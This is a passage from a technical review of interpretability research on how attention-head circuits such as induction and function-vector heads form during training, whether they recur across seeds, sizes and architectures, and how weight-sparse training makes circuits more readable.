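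Another experiment used natural passages, selected so that more or fewer of them contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster, but it didn't clearly change when the rise began. The correlation between repetition and the emergence point was −0.64, which is hard to interpret with so few settings. Engineers might still use repetition to promote the circuit, even if it mainly affects how strong the heads become.

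A final experiment used artificial languages. When each token was drawn independently of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with a frequency and reliability of 0.9. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in a language that had both categories of similar words and a few very common words among many rare ones, as natural languages do. Well above the boundary, neither property mattered. These results depend partly on the prefix-matching score, which may miss another mechanism. In some languages without links between neighbouring tokens, heads raised the logit of the right token despite low scores.

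### A derivation with three parameters

Aoyama and colleagues fitted their law to observations rather than deriving it from how training works. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) attempts a derivation for a much simpler model, which has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP blocks. The model receives *N* pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label.

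Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training, however large the model is. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each update uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Under these conditions, neither the data nor the starting weights can move training out of the 19-dimensional space these numbers describe.

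Only three of the 19 numbers grew large in experiments, and together they make up an induction head:

- *α* makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the job of a previous-token head.
- *β* makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item.
- *γ* makes the output copy whatever label the second layer has retrieved.

When the researchers froze the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly faster.

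They then proved that the three always emerge in the order *γ*, *β*, *α*. At the start, both layers attend evenly to the whole context and return a blend of everything in it. That blend contains a little of the right label, so copying it to the output already helps, and *γ* grows first. The signal for *β* is weaker because it depends on the traces of items that the untrained first layer happens to pass on. Once *β* and *γ* are in place, the gradient for attending to the previous item is strong, and *α* grows quickly.

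The time for *γ* grows in proportion to *N*, while the times for *β* and *α* grow in proportion to *N*², so doubling the number of pairs makes the whole circuit take about four times as long to form. This second proof also assumes that only the three numbers can change, that all the inputs are at right angles to one another, and that the final item always comes from the last pair.

The result seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that longer contexts reduce the number of updates. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the simple model, each sequence contains one question, so a longer context only adds wrong answers. In ordinary text, the model learns from predicting every token, and longer passages contain more repeated pairs. The fitted law reflects both the added difficulty and the benefits of a longer context, but the derivation covers only the difficulty.

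The parts also form in a different order in real models. Dong found that in Pythia, a previous-token head appears before the induction head. One plausible explanation is that knowing the previous token helps to predict ordinary text in many ways, so the previous-token head can form before there is an induction head to use it. In the simple task, the previous-token head is useful only to the induction head.

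### Formation as a random escape

Dong proposed a different explanation for the sudden appearance of circuits, borrowed from the way crystals form in a cooling liquid. The noise in training keeps changing the weights a little, and most of these changes lead nowhere. A circuit appears when all its missing parts happen to line up in one attempt, because having all but one of them is worth nothing. In simplified form,

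*rate of formation = free sites × attempts × strength of the data's signal × e^(−βK) − rate of destruction*

Here *K* is the number of parts that have to line up, and *β* (unrelated to the *β* in the three-parameter model) sets how much each extra part reduces the chance of success. If *β* is 1, each extra part makes success 2.7 times rarer.

Dong tested the idea on small transformers that had to report whether the number of ones among *K* particular bits was odd or even. Knowing all but one of the bits gives no information about the answer, so partial progress is not rewarded. Some networks had already learned several of the parts before the test. With three parts still missing, tasks with three, four and five parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps. The number of steps depended mainly on how many parts were missing and hardly at all on the size of the finished circuit.

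This is good evidence for the theory on a task built to satisfy its central assumption. An induction circuit doesn't satisfy that assumption, because a previous-token head is useful by itself. Dong accepts this and applies the theory only to the last, slowest step of a circuit's formation.

To show that real circuits also work only when complete, Dong removed single circuit heads from Pythia models in 32 combinations of model, checkpoint and ability. A median of 17% of the ability remained, compared with 100% after removing a random head. But Dong had counted a head as part of a circuit only if removing it destroyed the ability, which largely guarantees this result. The experiment also concerns finished circuits, which could fail after losing one head even if training had assembled them gradually.

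The best evidence from real models is a forecast based on when previous-token heads form. In five Pythia models, induction heads reached a score of 0.5 at about 1.24 times the training step at which a previous-token head did. Dong used this ratio, unchanged, to predict when induction heads would reach that score in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was almost the same in OLMo 1B, which has a different architecture and training data.

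The test is easier to pass than it looks, because five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data. All used the same batch and context sizes, so Aoyama and colleagues' law would already predict that they form induction heads at about the same step. The forecast also doesn't depend on the theory of random escape, since any process in which the second part soon follows the first could produce a steady ratio.

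The size of the ratio is even evidence against the induction head forming through a rare random event. On Dong's own account, the ratio implies a *β* of only about 0.23 per part, so the induction head is hardly any rarer than the head it depends on. In the small test networks, waiting times were nearly the same in every run when the barrier was low, and became truly random only when it was high.

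Other experiments suggest that induction heads form fairly predictably. Aoyama and colleagues ran three seeds for each setting, and the standard deviation of the time to formation was only about 2% to 16% of the average. If formation were a single random event with a constant chance per step, the standard deviation would equal the average. Three seeds is a small sample, and the results could still fit a long fixed delay followed by a short random wait, but the random wait would then explain little of the timing.

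*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) likewise describes a steady build-up. The training examples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly over training rather than clustered around the sudden rise. The heads also kept developing when the researchers hid 95% of the examples during the critical window. A gradual build-up can still produce a sudden jump in the score, as happens with test accuracy in grokking.

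To treat formation as an escape, the theory also has to assume that the weights explore the possibilities around them thoroughly enough before the circuit appears. Dong acknowledges that nobody has proved this for transformers. Dong also withdrew some results because networks meant to add three or more numbers had learned a shortcut that needed only two parts, so their formation times did not show the effect of extra parts. The largest models in the study had 1.4 billion parameters.

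Some of Dong's experiments are useful even if the theory is wrong. In one, Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text with repeated passages mixed in. None of the 12 runs with 26% or less repeated material formed induction heads, but four of the five runs with 28% did. This threshold won't apply to normal pretraining, because Dong used far less text per update than Pythia's original training, which formed the heads without added repetition. But the experiment supports the finding that too little repetition can prevent the heads from forming.

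A run's history also mattered. After 3,600 steps on ordinary text alone, switching to a mixture with enough repetition no longer produced induction heads, although the loss had fallen normally throughout. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend allowed the model to learn induction heads again in all six runs. Dong inferred that other tasks had used up the available heads. If so, a rule based only on the current settings could fail in a run whose data changed partway through.

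### Which heads will carry the circuit

The emergence law predicts when induction heads will form, but not which head positions they will occupy. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same model three times, with identical starting weights in the attention layers and MLP blocks but different embeddings, tokenizers and data orders. The runs produced 12 induction heads among the model's 144 head positions, and no two runs had one in the same position.

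The positions of the induction heads became predictable only when the circuit already existed. When training started from a model already trained on other English text, with only its embeddings, output layer and tokenizer replaced, the heads stayed in nearly the same positions in every run.

Where induction heads first appear does not reliably predict where they end up. Xu followed three models, each using about 1 billion parameters per token, and found that the induction heads present when the circuit formed overlapped with the final ones by only about a third. Some early heads turned into attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token. Others came to detect duplicate tokens and still helped with induction. A researcher who labels the heads at an early checkpoint would therefore have to relabel them later.

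### Function-vector heads

The law also covers only induction heads, which may not be the most important circuit for in-context learning. If a prompt contains "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a capable model infers that the task is to give opposites. *Function-vector heads* carry a compact representation of such a task. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples, shuffled the answers to obscure the task, and replaced one head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable.

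They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks that the model had to infer from examples. Removing induction heads while preserving the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads, at least in models with more than 1 billion parameters. This weakens the broad hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues but doesn't contradict their 2022 study, which measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for that difference in all but the smallest models.

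In Pythia, function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 of 143,000, long after induction heads, and their scores kept rising slowly until the end of training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that they emerge later than induction heads in models that gain layers during training or reuse the same layers several times. Nobody has published a law that predicts when function-vector heads form. Because their scores rise gradually, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as the emergence point.

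Induction heads may help predict when function-vector heads will form, because many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. If induction is a necessary first step, function-vector heads can't form before induction heads do. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and Yin and Steinhardt present the idea as a conjecture.

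Such a forecast also requires someone to have already identified the circuit. GPT-2, released in 2019, contains function-vector heads, but researchers did not describe function vectors until 2023.

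## Whether the same circuits return in a retrained, larger or differently built model

Developers often retrain, enlarge and redesign their models, so an explanation of a circuit is much more useful if it also applies to the next model. The small networks trained on group operations repeatedly learned the same algorithm, but their representations differed from run to run. Language models are harder to compare, because two of their circuits can be similar in some respects and different in others.

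*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which circuits in different models may be similar. Two circuits may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the space of possible weights. An attention head's number within its layer can't be used to compare locations across models, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's behavior. Similar location can therefore only mean a similar layer or relative depth.

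### A new random seed

The smallest change is to train the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* for 26 configurations of a GPT-style model, ranging from two layers and 7 million parameters to GPT-2 small's 12 layers and 124 million. The configurations differed in depth, number of heads per layer, optimiser and whether they had MLP blocks. The researchers trained 50 copies of each configuration with two, four or eight layers, but only five of each with 12 layers.

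To match heads across copies, they compared attention patterns. A head's pattern on a prompt is a table of how much each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between two heads' tables, which is 1 for identical patterns, and averaged it over 100 prompts. For each head in one copy, they then found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy:

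*stability of a head = similarity to its best match in another copy, averaged over all the other copies*

If a head's best matches in three other copies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its stability is 0.7.

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the last layer. Deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly.

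Even unrelated heads have stability scores well above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. A stability of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of the heads came back. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far have a similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that fall may come from the measure itself. Picking the best of eight or sixteen candidates also raises the score, and two heads can share the same match.

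The dip in stability in the middle layers may partly reflect how distinctive the heads there were. Heads in the early and late layers closely resembled others in the same layer, so almost any of them would have a good match in another copy. But circuit diagrams assign particular jobs to particular heads, so low stability among distinctive heads is still an obstacle to reusing a diagram.

Instability also seemed to affect important heads. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, losing a less stable head in a later layer tended to damage the model more than losing a stable one beside it, though the correlations were small and noisy.

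Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in every model without them, while prediction error hardly changed. Layers with larger query weights had also tended to be less stable, which fits the idea that unchecked weight growth makes separately trained copies diverge. Since weight decay is common in language-model training, the results without it may understate how stable heads are in larger models.

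Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more similar across copies than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, because different sets of heads can add up to the same information. However, they used centred kernel alignment to compare the streams and a different measure to compare the heads, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

The study doesn't establish what happens in a frontier model, because greater depth reduced stability while AdamW increased it, and the largest models tested had 124 million parameters and only five copies each.

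### Similar timing in different layers

Bali and colleagues compared finished models. To compare models throughout training, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released *PolyPythias*, a set of 45 new runs of the Pythia models, with nine seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

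Trott tracked previous-token heads in four of these sizes. In every size, attention to the previous token rose sharply around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens). The attention curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. The heads' location was less regular. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest head appeared in either layer 3 or layer 4.

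In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern for heads that help with ambiguous words. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so they looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the adjective. In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

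The evidence for regular timing is weaker than the correlations suggest. These curves start flat and rise steeply once, so almost any two of them would correlate strongly. The gap in Pythia's checkpoints just before step 1,000 hides timing differences of several hundred steps. The runs also use the same batch size and context size, which would make similar timing likely anyway. Across the seeds, both studies measured only where heads attend and did not remove heads to see what they do.

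Models that pass a milestone together do not necessarily become more alike. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia models at each size, each trained from a different seed. Up to about step 256, the models grew more similar because they were all learning how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when many of these heads form, their predictions diverged even though every model was improving. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. On rare tokens, the models ended up less alike than they started.

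Van der Wal and colleagues likewise found that finished runs agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers with sudden spikes in their loss, and a forecast based on typical seeds could fail for such runs.

### The same algorithm through longer training and in larger models

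The best-known evidence that a circuit can outlast changes in its parts comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint, the researchers kept the smallest circuit they could find that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

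In the 160-million-parameter model, individual heads changed function while performance stayed steady. One head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main *successor head*, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost its role near the end of training as a head in a later layer took over.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model identifies indirect objects. They then measured three of its steps at earlier checkpoints:

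*importance of a step = effect of disrupting the chosen heads / effect of disrupting everything that could feed the same destination*

If disrupting the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers lowers the correct name's lead by 1.2, and disrupting every earlier signal to them lowers it by 2, the step scores 60%. Once the circuit had formed, scores were generally above 50% and did not shift suddenly when heads changed roles. They were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

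The match across sizes was not exact. The 160-million-parameter model did not use the duplicate token heads that larger models used. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. In Pythia, negative name mover heads mostly suppressed the wrong name, which helped the model, whereas in GPT-2 small they had the opposite effect.

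This is good evidence that the main steps persisted, but other things may have changed. The scores test only for steps the researchers had already found, and a step that scores 50% leaves half of the effect unexplained. The Pythia models all learned from the same data, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

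Later studies support the findings on changing roles and regular timing, and Xu also saw changing roles in induction heads. It is less certain that the circuit itself persists, because the indirect-object circuit that Li and Subramani studied lost most of its necessity during the short final stage of OLMo-2-1B's training. Pythia's training had no comparable stage, so results from Pythia may not apply to models whose training data changes near the end.

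A head's job can also look different in a larger model, so labels from a smaller one may not carry over. Rivière and Trott inserted words to make phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, one of the two main heads stopped attending to "friendly" and attended to "of", which suggests that it had mostly been tracking the previous token. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the adjective. Removing the chosen heads did about 30 times more damage in the smaller model, probably because the larger one has 16 times as many heads and more of them overlap in function.

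### Why shared parts are a poor measure

Some researchers compare models by counting the parts their circuits share, but circuits vary considerably even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task in the same model. In a study of subject–verb agreement in five models, Makou and colleagues found that circuits for common and rare words overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of similar words. A difference between two models' circuits therefore means little unless it is larger than the variation within a single model.

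*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* reports circuit overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82 between a 7-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.38 to 0.73 between model families. Arithmetic circuits matched best. The method first pairs up features whose activations correlate, which favours a match. This probably explains why the overlaps between the two Llama models are higher than those between two versions of a task inside one model, and it means the two sets of figures are not comparable.

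Researchers can compare models by checking whether the same pattern appears in each, without counting shared parts. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared agreement circuits across languages. Circuits for two languages whose verbs change with the subject were more alike than circuits for one such language and one whose verbs don't change. English circuits were more like those of the first group when the verb took an ending, as in "she walks". These effects had the same direction in every model family but varied in size. Researchers could use this result to predict the direction of the effects in a new model, but not which heads would be involved.

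### Six models and two kinds of attention

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argued that the type of attention shapes circuits more than the number of parameters does. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 heads but only two sets of keys and values.

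Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped queries, testing each family on facts that all its models knew. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage.

| Model | Attention | Indirect objects | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
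| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen circuits look far more concentrated at every size. Most deployed frontier models share keys and values in some way, so Venkatesh suggested that these models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

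The comparison cannot support that conclusion because its six models come from only two families, which also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Testing three sizes of Qwen does not separate the effect of grouped queries from the effects of other differences between the families. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped queries. The prompts for facts also differed, with the Pythia models completing statements and the Qwen models answering questions.

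The removals may not be equivalent in Qwen and Pythia either. Venkatesh removed heads by setting values to zero, and in these Qwen models six or seven heads share each set of values. One removal can therefore disable much more of a Qwen layer than of a Pythia layer, which would make Qwen's circuits look more concentrated even if its useful computation were as spread out as Pythia's.

These single heads may also not be specific to the tasks. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head was in the first layer for both indirect objects and facts, and damage that early could disrupt almost anything the model does later. Venkatesh's controls included removing a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that many tasks depend on the first-layer head. A better control would check whether removing that head also destroys unrelated abilities.

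The counts are not very stable. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it knew, instead of only those the smaller Pythia models also knew, the number of removals fell from 93 to 4. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's table gives the number for facts as one, but its text gives eight. Location also varied with model size in the Qwen family, where the decisive head for indirect objects was in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the other two.

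The results are still a reason not to assume that circuits become steadily more diffuse as models grow. They show a large difference between two model families, and the cause of that difference is unknown.

Studies of more radical design changes have conflicting results. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture that processes text without attention heads. It found an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and 5% of features were transferable. But *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found similar mechanisms in the two architectures. Features with similar activity can have different functions, so the answer depends heavily on what researchers compare.

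### The same programming concepts at different depths

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) examines separately which concepts a model represents and where it represents them. It compares two code models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on Python and Rust. Programming languages suit this comparison because their grammar supplies a fixed list of concepts, such as loops and imports. Wilam tested 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust.

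For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in different ways and found the MLP neurons that were active on all of them. Other prompts contained the same keyword without the concept, for example the word "for" in a comment instead of a loop. Comparing the two gives

*concept fraction = neurons active only for the concept / all neurons active for the concept*

If 1,000 neurons are active for real loops and 900 of them are also active for the bare word "for", the concept fraction is 0.1.

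The two models agreed fairly well on which concepts had high fractions. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, so one model's ranking accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other's. But concept-specific activity peaked at very different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen (roughly two-thirds of the way through) and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek (roughly one-fifth). Each model used similar layers for both languages. Activity also built up differently across the layers, with an early spike for some concepts in Qwen and a smooth later rise in DeepSeek.

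The layers that contain loops in Qwen would have been the wrong place to look for them in DeepSeek, but a list of concepts from Qwen would still have been a reasonable guide to which concepts DeepSeek represents most distinctly.

The two models' agreement on concepts does not establish that they share algorithms. Wilam identified sets of active neurons but did not trace how they connect, so these sets are not circuits in the fuller sense. Part of the agreement may also reflect the keywords, since both models were given the same ones and Wilam found that the concept fraction depends strongly on how ambiguous a keyword is. Wilam tested the effect of removing neurons only in Qwen and only for Python. Four of the seven concepts clearly gave the expected result, two gave it weakly and one failed.

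### What a forecast has to specify

The studies suggest that concepts, algorithms, timing and location recur to different degrees. Which of these researchers need to predict depends on how they will use the forecast. They can use a list of likely concepts to decide what to look for, but they need the algorithm to explain how a model reaches its answers. To monitor or edit a mechanism, they also need its location, which so far they have had to find again in each model. Predicting timing mainly helps them choose which checkpoints to save and examine.

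| What may recur | Evidence in language models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Two code models partly agreed on which concepts had dedicated neurons | No third model tested |
| Algorithm | The main steps for indirect objects recurred in Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters | One model family and easy tasks |
| Time of formation | Several kinds of head appeared at similar steps across Pythia seeds and sizes | Same batch and context sizes |
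| Location | Depth was roughly similar across seeds, but very different between the two code models | Exact heads not predictable |

To count as a forecast, a claim has to come before anyone examines the new model. Wilam made such a forecast about a third code model, where an early peak in concept-specific activity should go together with smoother growth over the layers and more sharing of neurons between languages. If correct, this would let researchers predict a whole pattern from one measurement, but Wilam has not tested it, and someone would still have to measure the peak first.

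Shao and colleagues came closest to predicting location. They took importance scores for the heads and MLP blocks of a small model and learned a mapping that converts them into scores for a larger one:

*predicted scores in the large model = scores in the small model × learned mapping*

They learned the mapping from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to a 3-billion-parameter one on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. They then measured how much of the larger model's behaviour the highest-ranked parts preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The predicted circuits scored 0.44, compared with 0.38 for a direct search of the larger model and 0.25 for a random mapping. When the researchers scrambled the small model's scores, the average fell to about 0.30, so the mapping used information about the small model's circuit.

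This is a forecast about a new task rather than a new model, because learning the mapping required running the larger model many times. The predictions were worse when the two models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen2.5 models. The predicted scores show which parts matter but not what they do. The predictions may have beaten the direct search partly because that search is unreliable.

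Dong used previous-token heads to predict when induction heads would form in models that had not been used to set the rule. The median error was between 4.4% and 13.0% across six definitions of when a head had formed. With random heads in place of previous-token heads, the error was 42.5%, no better than guessing. But the method cannot predict anything until a previous-token head has been observed in the new model, and Dong tested it on models that had already finished training. It predicts when one known circuit will appear, but not in which layer, and it does not predict circuits that nobody has identified.

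None of these studies recorded a prediction of which algorithm a new model would learn and where it would be located, then checked it. A modest test would take little compute. Researchers could predict when previous-token heads will form in a tenth new seed of the smallest Pythia model, which layers they will occupy and what will happen when someone removes them, then train the model and check. Results from the earlier seeds suggest that the predicted timing would be right and the predicted layer would be right about half the time. Making such predictions for frontier models is harder because the abilities that most concern safety researchers may not exist in any model small enough to study first.

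Researchers have made more progress in forecasting other aspects of training than in forecasting circuits. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to predict the course of training runs from their setup. The models predicted loss curves much better than failures or reward curves, which track a model's score during reinforcement learning. After training on fewer than a thousand logged runs, a 2-billion-parameter model predicted loss curves as well as Claude Opus 5. The paper notes that researchers least often write up the outcomes its models predicted worst. Records of circuits are even scarcer, and a similar predictor for circuits would need many training runs with their circuits labelled in the same way. Current search methods often disagree about which parts to label.

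## Training models to have readable or chosen circuits

Researchers can't yet forecast a new model's circuits in much detail, but they can try to influence them during training. One approach restricts a model's weights so that whatever circuits form are easier to read. Another selects training text that makes a particular circuit form sooner.

### Holding most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to every dimension of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

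The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Its nodes were much finer than attention heads or MLP blocks. They included single neurons and single entries in a head's query, key or value vectors. The search gives every node an on/off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

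*task loss + penalty × number of nodes left on*

A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. The researchers usually required a task loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits passed the usual tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

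Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the researchers measured circuit size. They mainly counted edges, which are the nonzero weights between a circuit's nodes. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. But Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

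### Closing a quotation mark

One of the 20 tasks is to close a Python string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges.

In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another indicates which kind it is, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark. Its value comes from the second neuron, so it copies the kind of mark to the end of the string:

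*attention score at a position = constant × detector signal at that position*

*signal at the end of the string = kind of mark at the position attended to*

A positive signal raises the logit of a closing double mark, and a negative one raises the logit of a closing single mark.

Unlike the analyses of GPT-2 small and Chinchilla, this account leaves no whole MLP block or attention head unexplained, but it covers only one task. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's key and value entries have to the rest of the model. Treating the query as constant is also a simplification, since fixing it at one value across all the training data did about 18% as much harm to the model's predictions as removing it.

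The researchers used a second circuit, which counts brackets, to predict the model's mistakes. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. As predicted, the model mistook long nested lists for simple ones. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake.

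Both the complete model and the isolated circuit made these errors, which is good evidence that the complete model uses the average. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists, which suggests they have a similar weakness, though different circuits could produce the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of one researcher's time. They had picked those three because they looked simple. They thought the connections in the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without prompts designed for the task.

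### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Much of this gap comes from hardware, because GPUs are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. An H100 GPU performs about 16 times as many operations per second on its dense matrix hardware as on its other units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and they conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

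Making a model of fixed size sparser, by allowing fewer nonzero weights, made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, because those weights could go in more places. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. This is discouraging for larger projects, since frontier models train on far more text than the 35 billion tokens in this dataset.

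OpenAI's researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still called this a challenge in their November 2026 survey. The OpenAI researchers hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, then look for the same patterns in frontier models. This would work only if sparse and dense models learn similar circuits.

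In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the OpenAI paper's lead author, described having to train a special model as a downside of the method rather than its purpose. According to Gao, the method's main advantage is that it guarantees few interactions between parts and avoids interference weights, the irrelevant or harmful connections that complicate the study of dense models.

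### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

To apply the method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with *bridges*. Before each attention or MLP block, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation and also rewards the sparse model for reproducing the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

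The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. They found the part of the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In another test, they changed a signal that distinguishes "while True", which needs a colon after it, from "return True", which doesn't. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

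The experiments show that the bridges can locate information the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes it in the same way as the sparse model. The sparse model could reach similar activations by different steps, a problem that transcoders share. Gao and colleagues called the results preliminary. They suggested saving computing power on a frontier model by training a linked sparse model on only a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

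*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that continues training a finished model with a penalty on its attention connections while holding its original loss steady. This takes less compute than training a second model, but the extra training may reorganise the model, so a circuit found afterwards could differ from the one it had before.

### Circuits that pruning can create

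The search for a small circuit can produce a misleading explanation. To show this, Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sparse model had to continue sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Given enough nodes, a search can apparently build a mechanism by choosing which ones to switch off.

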